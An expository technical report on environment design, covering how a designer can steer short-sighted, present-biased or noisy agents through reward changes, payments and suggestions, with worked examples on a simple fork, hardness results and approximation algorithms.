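# Steering boundedly rational agents through reward modification and action suggestions

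## The setting: a designer, an agent and two ways to influence it

Environment design is the problem of influencing a decision-maker by changing its environment. The designer cares what happens but cannot act herself, so the actions are left to an agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program. She can make only limited changes, and which ones serve her best depends on how the agent makes decisions. In the early theory, the agent is a perfect planner. Later work studies boundedly rational agents, which look only a few steps ahead, give too much weight to the present, or choose with some randomness.

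*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) starts from everyday cases. An online retailer wants a sale but cannot make the purchase for the shopper, so it offers a coupon. A website that depends on its users to rate content gives them badges or virtual points. An AI assistant sends a reminder to someone who wants to spend less time on social networks. The retailer and the website pursue their own goals, while the assistant serves a goal the person already has.

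None of these designers can simply give orders. A shop, for example, has no authority over its customers. The designer often cannot redesign the agent either, according to Zhang, Chen and Parkes in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009), because the agent is a person with their own preferences or a robot limited by its hardware. Employers have the same problem with staff who have discretion. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

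### The decision process and the two reward functions

The usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the rule may change over time.

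*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models physical therapy, for example, as a daily choice between doing the exercises and skipping them. The state is how far the patient's shoulder has recovered. Exercising is unpleasant now but may move the shoulder one stage forward, while skipping risks losing a stage or dropping out of the programme. The large reward comes only at full recovery. One patient may skip because recovery seems too distant to count and another because the exercises hurt a great deal, so different remedies may help them even though they behave the same way.

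Yu and Ho add a second reward function to the MDP. The agent receives $R_a(s,a)$ and the designer receives $R_p(s,a)$, where $p$ stands for "principal", economists' term for the designer. Only the agent acts, so the designer's reward depends entirely on what the agent does. Both parties know the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. The designer also knows the agent's rewards and its bias. This is a generous assumption, and researchers drop it when they try to infer both from behaviour.

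The designer moves first. She changes the environment, and the agent then chooses its policy in the environment it finds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who studied markets with a leader and a follower. To choose well she has to predict the agent's response to every change she might make, which gives her a bi-level problem: an optimisation with another party's optimisation inside it. If $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$, she maximises

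$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s} p_t(s)\,R_p(s,\pi(s,t)),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy in the changed environment, subject to a budget $B$. Her spending does not reduce this sum. The budget is the only thing that restrains her.

Papers count different things against the designer's budget, so their budgets are not directly comparable. When Yu and Ho's designer changes rewards in advance, the full size of every change counts, even if the agent never reaches the state where the change applies. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) counts only the incentives the agent can expect to collect under the policy it ends up following, and it rules out negative incentives. Leaving discounting aside, an incentive in a state that the agent reaches one time in ten therefore uses ten times as much of the budget under Yu and Ho's rule.

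### Models of the agent

A small example can distinguish the main models. An agent chooses between Left and Right. Left gives a reward of 3 immediately and ends the task. Right gives rewards of 0, 0 and then 10, with no further choices. The designer gets the same amount as the agent from these rewards, so both would do best if the agent chose Right.

The models differ in a discount function $d(t)$, the weight that the agent gives to a reward $t$ steps away, with $d(0)=1$. The perceived value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the weighted sum of the rewards the agent expects afterwards:

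$$Q(s,a,t)=R_a(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'>t} d(t'-t)\,R_a(s_{t'},a_{t'})\Big].$$

Here the $a_{t'}$ are the actions that the agent, at time $t$, believes it will take later. The agent picks the action with the highest perceived value.

With consistent discounting, $d(t)=\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so the agent never changes its plan merely because time has passed. This is the standard model. An agent with $\gamma$ at or near 1 is patient.

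A short-sighted agent has $d(t)=\gamma^t$ up to some number of steps $\tau$ and $d(t)=0$ beyond it. With $\tau=0$ it cares only about the immediate reward. Papers count the horizon differently. *Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how such biases affect reward inference, counts the immediate reward as the first step, so its horizon $h$ equals $\tau+1$. It also treats a low $\gamma$ as a separate kind of myopia, in which the weight on rewards shrinks with distance but never reaches zero.

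Present bias is the tendency to give immediate rewards and costs extra weight. A common formula for it is hyperbolic discounting, $d(t)=1/(1+kt)$ with $k>0$, which goes back to Mazur (1987). Yu and Ho illustrate the bias with two questions. Most people would rather have 11 dollars in 101 days than 10 dollars in 100 days, but many would take 10 dollars now over 11 tomorrow. Someone whose discounting is consistent over time can't make both choices, but a hyperbolic discounter with $k$ above 0.1 per day does. Researchers still use such questions to measure people's discounting. One test problem in *Step-DAD* (2025), a paper on choosing experiments adaptively, is a sequence of choices between some amount now and 100 dollars after a delay.

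| Agent | Left seems worth | Right seems worth | Choice | Would go Right with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, γ = 1 | 3 | 10 | Right | γ above about 0.55 |
| Short-sighted, τ = 1, γ = 1 | 3 | 0 | Left | τ of 2 or more |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 3 | 10/5 = 2 | Left | k below 7/6 |

The short-sighted agent and the hyperbolic agent make the same mistake, the first because it does not see the 10 and the second because it discounts the 10 to 2. A designer who assumed either agent was patient would leave the fork unchanged and collect 3 when she could have had 10.

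The hyperbolic agent is time-inconsistent if it learns of the fork one step before reaching it. At that point, Left seems worth 3/3 = 1 and Right 10/7, about 1.43, so the agent plans to go Right. One step later, the values are 3 and 2, and it goes Left. A naive agent does not foresee this change, while a sophisticated agent does and plans around it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) illustrates both types in a grid world, a board of squares with rewards on some of them. The naive agent sets out for a large reward, passes close to a smaller one and stops there. The sophisticated agent takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing the smaller reward. Yu and Ho's hyperbolic agent is naive, so what it expects to do later can differ from what it does.

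"Hyperbolic" also covers more than one formula. *Human irrationality* has a version that discounts again at each step of the planning calculation, by an amount that depends on the value still to come. With $k=2$ at the fork, that version makes Right seem worth about 0.24 instead of 2. The agent still goes Left, but the incentive needed to make it go Right is much larger. A designer can therefore make little use of an estimate of $k$ until she knows which formula it belongs to.

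The last model adds noise. Under softmax choice the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\rho(s,a,t)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a,t)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a',t)}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it settles on the action with the highest perceived value. The hyperbolic agent at the fork, with perceived values of 3 and 2, goes Left 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta=3$. The short-sighted agent, with 3 and 0, already goes Left 95% of the time at $\beta=1$. A softmax agent is most likely to choose an action it values less when the perceived values are close. Softmax can be combined with any of the discount functions, and Yu and Ho use it mainly for mathematical convenience, because the agent's response then varies smoothly with the incentives.

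### Rewards, payments and suggestions

Yu and Ho give the designer two ways to influence the agent, and both work through what the agent earns.

In reward modification, the designer replaces $R_a(s,a)$ with $R_a(s,a)+c(s,a)$ before the agent starts, where $c$ may be positive or negative. The agent then plans with the new rewards. A website does this when it redesigns its badges. In the fork example, the designer might announce that the second step of Right will also give a reward.

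An action nudge is a payment $c(s,a,t)\ge 0$ that the designer offers at the moment of choice for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a,t)+c(s,a,t)$. Examples are the coupon that appears when a shopper opens a certain page and a cash payment for turning Right. The agent does not anticipate these payments, so they don't change what it expects from the future. A modified reward later on can change what the agent does now, provided the agent looks that far ahead. The two methods also differ in cost, since one redesign can serve every later visitor to a website, while a coupon costs the retailer money each time a shopper uses it.

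An action suggestion recommends an action without changing the agent's reward. Yu and Ho include reminders among their motivating examples, but their model can't represent a reminder alone, because every intervention in it changes a reward. This leaves open why an agent that maximises its perceived value would follow a suggestion.

One reason is that the designer may know something the agent does not. In an example from *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems* (2025), short-sighted drivers choose between two routes, and each driver does worse as more of the others take the same route. Only the designer knows the condition of the first route that day. She sends each driver a message that reveals some of what she knows, which can change the driver's choice without changing any payoff.

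Suggestions can also coordinate several agents who know everything the designer knows. *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) studies two agents who are free to ignore the designer's recommendations. It requires that following them be each agent's best choice at every time and after every possible history, given that the other agent follows too. If there is only one agent, and it is perfectly rational and has the same information as the designer, the same condition lets her recommend only actions that are already optimal for it. A suggestion can then only help the agent choose between equally good actions.

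Many people follow advice some of the time for reasons no one has written into a reward function. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this behavior without explaining it. In their model, a person follows the recommended policy with weight $\theta$, the adherence level, and their usual policy with weight $1-\theta$. Artificial agents can work out for themselves how much to rely on advice. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), they estimate the reliability of whoever makes the suggestions.

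A fourth possibility is to change the agent's bias temporarily and leave the environment as it is. Nofshin and colleagues let their AI system raise a person's discount factor for one step at a time, for instance through a guided exercise in which the person imagines a future event as if it were happening now.

In behavioural economics, the word "nudge" excludes payments. *Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defines it as something that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, but not subsidies, taxes or fines. By that standard, an action nudge is a small subsidy, and an action suggestion is much closer to a true nudge. This report calls the behavioural economists' kind a choice-architecture nudge.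 The standard example is automatic enrolment in American retirement plans. According to a study cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), it raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86% while leaving everyone free to opt out.

Even there, "nudge" is ambiguous. In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) distinguish three meanings of the word. A nudge can be an intervention that barely alters the conditions of choice, one that uses failures of rationality, or one that reduces the harm those failures do. They show that none of these meanings implies another. A payment that gets the short-sighted agent to go Right fits the third meaning well but the first badly.

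### Where the question came from

Zhang and Parkes called their version of the problem policy teaching. Their examples were a teacher who gives gold stars and a firm that offers discounts. Their agent was fully rational in that it could solve its own MDP exactly, but they assumed that it responds to the current incentives and never misbehaves in the hope of a better offer later. The following year, Zhang, Chen and Parkes generalised the idea to environment design, starting from the same assumption.

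Economists had long studied related questions. In principal-agent theory, a firm writes a contract for an employee whose effort it often cannot observe. In mechanism design, an authority sets the rules of a game so that people will reveal what they know, and then makes the decision itself. Zhang, Chen and Parkes noted that their designer, by contrast, can usually see what the agent does, meets it repeatedly, may change things other than money, and leaves the final action to the agent. How much this setting differs from mechanism design depends on how broadly one defines the term. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classifies writing a reward function for a single learning agent as mechanism design with one participant.

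The 2009 framework already allowed for a limited agent, since any computational limits could go into the function that describes how the agent decides. In 2022, Yu and Ho extended it to agents from behavioural economics. A separate line of work began in 2014, when Kleinberg and Oren represented a long task as a network of steps and modelled how a present-biased agent moves through it. Belova and colleagues added a designer who may alter the network in 2024, and *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) builds on that work.

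### What "NP-hard" means

Zhang and Parkes proved their problem NP-hard, and Yu and Ho proved the same for reward modification. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is smaller than NP.

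A designer can make many possible changes, each of which uses some of her budget and brings some benefit, but the budget cannot cover them all. Choosing the best set is the knapsack problem, a classic NP-hard problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, and Zhang and Parkes built their hardness proof on it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however, so small problems, and larger ones with a helpful structure, may still be easy.

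Recent results have not changed this. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables, $n$. Both come with formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The running time of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) grows more slowly than any such exponential, but it can still grow far faster than any fixed power of $n$. Whether P equals NP therefore remains open, and the hardness proofs for environment design stand. The refutations have no practical effect either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is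 more than any computer could store.

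## Theory: computing changes to the agent's rewards

A designer who modifies an agent's rewards has to decide which policy she wants it to follow and which changes will get it to do so. The changes are easy to compute once she has chosen the policy, at least if the agent is rational, but choosing the policy is much harder.

### The cheapest payments for one chosen policy

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, solve the easy part for a rational agent whose rewards the designer knows. In their model, rewards belong to states, so the agent receives $R(s)+\Delta(s)$ in state $s$, where $\Delta(s)\ge 0$ is the designer's payment. Let $\pi_T$ be the policy she wants and $P_{\pi_T}$ the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows it. The agent's values under that policy are then $(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R+\Delta)$. The policy is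 optimal for the agent exactly when no single departure from it pays:

$$(P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R+\Delta)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_a$ is the transition matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. Each row compares the states that the chosen policy leads to with those that $a$ leads to. Ng and Russell derived this condition in 2000 to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and Zhang and Parkes use it to choose rewards that produce a desired behaviour.

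The matrices depend only on the transition probabilities and the chosen policy, both of which are fixed, so the condition is linear in the unknown payments. The designer's expected spending is also linear in the payments. Finding the payments that minimize this spending is therefore a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

The cheapest payments leave the agent indifferent between the chosen policy and some alternative. Zhang and Parkes replace the zero on the right-hand side with a small $\varepsilon>0$ so that the agent strictly prefers the chosen policy and the outcome doesn't depend on how it breaks ties. Payments attached to states can't always achieve this. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. For staying to be optimal in both, the states must be equally good, but then moving is just as good as staying. A designer who can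 pay for actions can avoid this problem by paying the agent to stay.

The linear program relies on the agent being rational. A rational agent that follows the chosen policy today also expects to follow it tomorrow, so the designer knows which future the agent considers when it compares actions. A naive present-biased agent may be wrong about what it will do later, and the added rewards can change what it expects. The designer can fix these expectations and solve a linear program for each combination of them, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Only the agent with $\tau=0$ is simpler than the rational one, because it has no expectations and the reward added to the chosen action only has to cover the difference in immediate reward.

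### Choosing which policy to induce

Most designers want a good outcome and do not mind which policy produces it. A designer could run the linear program for every policy and keep the best one within her budget, but the number of policies is enormous. Zhang and Parkes's experiments on value-based policy teaching went up to 20 states and 5 actions, which already allows $5^{20}$ policies, about 95 trillion.

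They prove that this version is NP-hard by turning the knapsack problem into an MDP. An agent passes $n$ items in turn and takes or leaves each one. Taking item $i$ gives the agent a reward of $-c_i$ and the designer a reward of $v_i$, once the rewards have been scaled to cancel out discounting. Without added reward, the agent takes nothing. Adding $c_i$ to the agent's reward for item $i$ is just enough to make it take the item, so the designer has to pick the most valuable set of items whose $c_i$ fit within her budget. Choosing items in order of value per unit of budget can fail. Suppose her budget is 10 and three items require 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 10, 8 and 8. The first item has the highest value per unit, but choosing it leaves too little budget for either of the others, so she gets 10 instead of the 16 she would get from the other two.

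*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* extends the hardness result to Yu and Ho's model, in which the agent may be biased. A variant of the knapsack construction shows why bias does not make the problem easier. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) send the agent at random to one of $n$ separate choices, each with a cost $c_i$ to the agent and a value $v_i$ to the designer. The agent bears the cost immediately and nothing follows, so patient, short-sighted and hyperbolic agents all behave alike, and the designer faces the same knapsack problem with each.

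Choosing reward changes can be hard even without a budget. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, by Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, studies a designer who wants the agent to avoid a list of forbidden actions and wants to change its rewards as little as possible. Many policies would satisfy her, and it is NP-hard even to come within a certain factor of the smallest change. That factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem becomes easy when the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

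Exact methods exist for problems of moderate size. Zhang and Parkes add a variable for each state and action that equals 1 if the agent takes that action there and 0 otherwise. The other conditions can then be linear, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer program. Solvers can rule out large groups of policies at once, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Two cases with fast approximations

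Ben-Porat and colleagues found two kinds of MDP in which finding the best reward changes is still NP-hard, but a designer can get close to the best result in polynomial time. Both results assume a rational agent.

The first is the stochastic tree, in which each state has only one predecessor, though chance may decide which branch the agent takes. Their algorithm, STAR, works from the leaves back to the root. For every state and every budget, it stores the best payoff the designer can get from that state onward, with the budget divided optimally among the branches below.

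This works because the cheapest payments leave a rational agent exactly as well off as without them, so payments further down the tree give it no more reason to go there. To change the agent's action in a given state, the designer therefore always pays the value of the agent's preferred action minus the value of the action she wants, both computed as if there were no payments.

STAR achieves at least the best payoff possible with budget $B$, provided the designer may spend $B(1+\alpha)$. With $m$ branches per state, its running time is proportional to $|A||S|m(|S|/\alpha)^3$, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. This is polynomial but can still be slow. For a tree with 100 states, two actions, two branches and 10% overspending, the expression is about $4\times10^{11}$, and halving the allowed overspending multiplies it by eight.

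The second kind is a deterministic process that ends after $H$ steps. Several routes may lead to the same state, so STAR could assign that state several different budgets. But because the process is deterministic, the designer can induce a policy exactly when it gives the agent at most $B$ less reward than the agent's best policy. In one of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, the agent's favourite path gives it 8 and the designer 2. Another path gives them 7 and 3.5, and the designer's favourite gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 therefore raises the designer's payoff from 2 to 3.5, and a budget of 2 raises it to 5.

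Their algorithm for this case, DFAR, lists the pairs of agent and designer payoffs available from each state and drops any pair that another pair beats. It keeps the lists short by rounding rewards to multiples of a small $\varepsilon$. The rounding lowers the designer's payoff by at most $H\varepsilon$ and requires at most $H\varepsilon$ of extra budget.

Neither guarantee holds for a present-biased agent. Take the hyperbolic agent with $k=2$ at the fork from the previous section, where Left gives 3 at once and Right gives 0, 0 and then 10. The agent values Left at 3 and Right at 2, so adding 1 to the reward for Right's first step makes it indifferent. One step before the fork, the agent already intends to go Right and values doing so at $10/7$, or about 1.43. The added reward raises that value to about 1.76. This makes the fork more attractive and can affect earlier choices, so the designer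 can no longer choose the added reward for each state separately.

### Yu and Ho's method for biased agents

Yu and Ho need a method that works with any of their discount functions. The designer chooses the changes $c$ to maximise the total expected reward she gets from the agent's policy $\pi$, subject to

$$\sum_{s,a}|c(s,a)|\le B\quad\text{and}\quad \pi=h(\tilde w).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the environment with the modified rewards $R_a+c$, and $h$ is the agent's way of planning, including its bias. For any $c$, the designer can compute the agent's policy by backward induction, from the last time step to the first, but finding a good $c$ is difficult.

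Testing small changes in $c$ is a poor way to find the best $c$, because the designer's payoff changes in jumps. Consider the short-sighted agent with $\tau=1$ and $\gamma=1$ at the fork. It sees a reward of 3 on the left and nothing on the right. If the designer adds a reward of $c$ to Right's first step, she receives 3 for any $c$ below 3 and 10 for any $c$ above it. At $c=1$, a small increase in $c$ doesn't change what she receives, so it gives no sign that a larger increase would help.

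Yu and Ho smooth out these jumps by replacing the agent's best choice with softmax choice. The chance of being in each state then follows from the choice probabilities $\rho$:

$$p_{t+1}(s)=\sum_{s'}\sum_{a}p_t(s')\,\rho(s',a,t)\,P(s|s',a).$$

Everything in the designer's payoff is now a smooth function of her payments, so she can calculate which direction improves it. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

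1. Pick a state and an action at random.
2. Recompute the agent's perceived values, its choice probabilities and the chance of being in each state.
3. Compute the derivative of the designer's payoff with respect to the payment for that state and action.
4. Change the payment by the derivative times a learning rate.

The published pseudocode doesn't enforce the budget, so an implementation has to add a step that does, such as scaling down the payments whenever they exceed $B$.

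At the fork, the short-sighted agent goes Right with probability

$$P(\text{Right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(3-c)}}.$$

The designer's expected payoff is $3+7P(\text{Right})$, and its derivative with respect to $c$ is $7\beta P(1-P)$, writing $P$ for $P(\text{Right})$. The choice of $\beta$ makes a large difference to how the algorithm behaves:

| β | P(Right) at c = 0 | Slope of the payoff at c = 0 | Updates needed to reach c = 3, learning rate 0.1 | Payment at which the agent goes Right 95% of the time |
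|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.43 | about 60 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.32 | about 40 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | about 1,300 | 4.0 |

At $\beta=1$ the slope at $c=0$ is large enough to follow. At $\beta=3$ it is about 120 times smaller, so an algorithm that stops when progress is slow would stop immediately. But a low $\beta$ is a poor model of an agent that always takes the better-looking option. Such an agent goes Right for any payment over 3, while under the model with $\beta=0.3$, 95% reliability requires a payment more than four times as large. A designer can begin with a low $\beta$ and raise it as the payments improve.

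The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the size of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten affects choices exactly as multiplying $\beta$ by ten does. Yu and Ho used $\beta=3$ in simulations where rewards did not exceed 1. For the fork, with its reward of 10, the equivalent value is $\beta=0.3$.

### What the error bound guarantees

Yu and Ho prove that the softmax agent's perceived values are close to those of the agent it stands in for:

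$$|Q^{\pi}(s,a,t)-Q^{\rho}(s,a,t)|\le O(e^{-\beta C})$$

for some constant $C>0$. The error shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows.

However, the constant cannot be the same in every environment. Suppose an agent looks ahead to a choice between two actions whose values differ by $g$. The deterministic agent expects to take the better one, while the softmax agent expects to take the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta g})$, so their valuations differ by $g/(1+e^{\beta g})$. For a fixed $g$, this falls exponentially in $\beta$. But for any $\beta$ there is some gap at which the error is about $0.28/\beta$, which falls much more slowly. Small gaps are common in this problem because a designer who wants to save money pays the agent only slightly more than is needed to change its choice.

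The bound also applies to the agent's estimates of its actions' values, but the designer cares about which actions the agent takes. At $c=3$, the short-sighted agent at the fork values both options equally. A softmax agent then goes Right half the time, however large $\beta$ is, while a deterministic agent goes the same way every time.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will find the best payments. Suppose the fork has a third option, Middle, which gives the short-sighted agent 2.5 and the designer 4, while Left and Right are unchanged. The designer has a budget of 3.2 and may only add payments. If she spent it all on Right, a deterministic agent would choose Right and she would get 10. But at $\beta=3$ with no payments yet, her payoff rises more than 200 times as fast with a payment for Middle as with one for Right, because the agent is already close to choosing Middle.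 The algorithm therefore spends the budget on Middle, after which the agent almost always chooses Middle and the designer gets about 4. Moving a little money to Right would make her payoff slightly worse, so she is stuck at a local optimum. Starting from several different sets of payments makes this less likely but does not rule it out, and since the problem is NP-hard, no fast method is likely to rule it out in general.

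### When to pay, and the cost of ignoring the bias

The agent's bias determines where on a path an added reward has the most effect. For the hyperbolic agent with $k=2$, rewards zero, one and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/3 and 1/5. The agent values Right at 1 less than Left, so the designer can close the gap by adding 1 to the reward on Right's first step, 3 on the second or 5 on the last. Lowering the reward for Left from 3 to 2 would also work, and under Yu and Ho's rule it would use as much of the budget as adding 1 to Right's first step.

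The short-sighted agent with $\tau=1$ needs a payment of 3, on either the first or the second step. It would ignore a payment on the last step, however large. A patient agent would not care when the money came. Yu and Ho's algorithm accounts for these differences automatically, since the derivative for each payment includes the weight the agent gives that payment. Deciding where to place rewards is a separate problem on longer tasks, where a present-biased agent can give up at any point.

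Yu and Ho prove that if a designer assumes the agent is rational when it is actually short-sighted, her payoff can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what she could have had. In the fork example, suppose the reward at the end of Right is a large number $M$ instead of 10. A designer who believes the agent is patient still changes nothing and gets 3. With the correct model, she would have added slightly more than 3 to the agent's reward on the first step and received $M$. She therefore gets $3/M$ of the possible payoff, which approaches zero as $M$ grows.

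The designer risks losing less at the same fork with a present-biased agent, because that agent never ignores the prize completely. With $k=2$, it goes Right without help once $M$ exceeds 15, so the designer always gets at least a fifth of what was possible. Her losses can still be extreme if the prize is further away. At a delay of 50 steps, the agent gives the prize a weight of 1/101, and the designer can miss out on a prize of up to 303.

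In these examples the opposite mistake costs much less. A designer who takes a patient agent for a short-sighted one pays about 3 to get it to do something it would have done anyway, which matters only if she needed the money elsewhere. But Yu and Ho's result is about the worst case, and only simulations or experiments can show how large the loss usually is.

### Leaving a margin for error

Even when a designer has the right model of the agent's bias, a small error can greatly reduce her payoff. If she offers the short-sighted agent an extra reward of 3.01 for going Right and it values that reward at 2.99, her payoff falls from 10 to 3. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies how to avoid such losses. In its motivating example, a network defender plants decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets, so the agent is an opponent whose rewards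 are uncertain.

In one example, an attacker on a small grid can reach a target worth 3 or a target worth 2. The defender may place up to 1 unit of reward on a square on the way to the lesser target, and she gains 1 if the attacker visits that square. If she places the whole unit, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker, and she gets 1 or 0 depending on how the attacker breaks the tie. Ben-Porat and colleagues deal with ties by adding a tiny extra bonus, but this defender has no budget left for one.

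Wu and colleagues choose payments with a margin for error, so that the designer still gets her best payoff if the agent misperceives them by less than a certain total amount. They prove that such payments exist whenever she could reach that payoff without using up her budget if the agent broke ties in her favor. They compute the payments with a mixed-integer program.

A margin also gives some protection against noisy choice. For a version of softmax choice in which $\beta$ again measures sharpness, Wu and colleagues show that the designer receives at least

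$$1-\frac{2\log|A|}{\beta\,b\,(1-\gamma)}$$

of the payoff she would get from a perfectly rational agent. Here $b$ is how much worse the agent's second-best policy is than its best, counting only policies without randomness. The guarantee is weak unless $\beta b$ is large. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, it promises nothing until $\beta b$ reaches about 14, and it takes about 140 to promise 90%.

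These results give no guarantee to a designer who has missed a bias altogether. Wu and colleagues' agent is nearly rational, in the sense that it makes a mistake less often the more it stands to lose. The short-sighted agent at the fork with prize $M$ always makes the same mistake, however much it loses.

### Pseudo-rewards

With all the methods so far, the designer chooses payments to suit a particular model of the agent. When the designer wants only what is best for the agent by its own long-run standards, another approach works regardless of the details of the agent's bias. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths use it to decide how many points or badges an app should award for an action.

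Let $V^*(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards if it chooses perfectly and discounts consistently at rate $\gamma$. By definition,

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

where $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ and arriving in $s'$. The best action therefore maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An agent with $\tau=0$ goes wrong only because it leaves out the second term. The designer can supply it by adding a pseudo-reward to each step:

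$$f(s,s')=\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

An agent that considers only the next reward now maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')]-V^*(s)$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action, the agent picks the optimal action.

A rational agent behaves as it did before. Over a whole path, the discounted pseudo-rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)\big)=-V^*(s_0),$$

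since each term cancels part of the next. That total depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their order does not change. The argument works for any function $\Phi(s)$ in place of $V^*(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that pseudo-rewards of this form, and no others, are certain to preserve the optimal policies of every MDP. A bonus for each step towards a goal, with no deduction for moving away, does not have this form. An agent can go round in circles and collect it again and again.

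At the fork with $\gamma=1$, $V^*$ is 10 at the start and stays at 10 along Right until the last step. With the pseudo-rewards added, Left gives $3-10=-7$ and Right gives 0, 0 and 0. In general, the best action has an expected reward of zero, and any other action has a negative one, equal in size to the long-run reward it loses. An agent that chooses well at every step expects zero throughout, so no later reward can make up for a loss now. The pseudo-rewards therefore help not only the agent with $\tau=0$ but also the other short-sighted and hyperbolic agents of the previous section, which choose correctly whatever their $\tau$ or $k$.

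The method would be expensive if the designer paid in money. At the fork she changes the rewards by 20 in total, 10 on Left and 10 on the last step of Right, while payments of 3 or 1 are enough if she knows the agent's bias. Points cost her almost nothing, but people may not value them as they do the original rewards. Lieder and Griffiths later tested points in experiments.

A designer may also want to add a constant to every step so that people see fewer negative scores. Lieder and Griffiths show that this is harmless in a task that continues indefinitely with discounting. At the fork, however, it can change the agent's choice, because Left takes one step and Right takes three. Subtracting 4 from every step would make Left worth $-11$ and Right $-12$ to a patient agent, which would then go Left. Adding a positive constant favours longer paths.

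The largest obstacle is that the designer needs $V^*$, so she must know the environment and the agent's preferences and have already solved the decision problem. When she can't, Lieder and Griffiths suggest using a rough estimate of $V^*$, such as one that rises steadily as the agent gets closer to the goal. Errors in the estimate do not mislead a rational agent, because the pseudo-rewards still have the required form. They can mislead a short-sighted agent, but a crude estimate is often good enough. At the fork, an agent with $\tau=0$ goes Right as long as the designer's estimate for the state after Right's first step is above 3, and the true value is 10. If she knows $V^*$ exactly, she also knows the best action in every state and could recommend it instead.

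## Theory: payments and suggestions at the moment of choice

A designer who knows which action she wants can wait until the agent is about to choose, then either pay the agent to take that action or suggest it, instead of changing the agent's rewards in advance. The best payments are easier to compute than the best reward changes. Suggestions cost nothing, but the agent needs a reason to follow them.

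### The price of an action

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, an action nudge makes one action more attractive at one moment and leaves the agent's view of the future as it was. If the agent would otherwise take action $\pi(s,t)$, the smallest payment that moves it to action $a$ is the gap in perceived value:

$$c(s,a,t)=Q(s,\pi(s,t),t)-Q(s,a,t).$$

At the fork from the earlier sections, Left gives 3 at once and Right gives 0, 0 and then 10. The payment needed to get the agent to go Right is 3 for the short-sighted agent with $\tau=1$ and 1 for the hyperbolic agent with $k=2$. A patient agent goes Right without payment.

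Because the agent does not anticipate nudges, a payment in one state does not change the payment needed to alter its action in any other state. Unlike with reward modification, the designer can therefore calculate all the required payments before deciding which to make.

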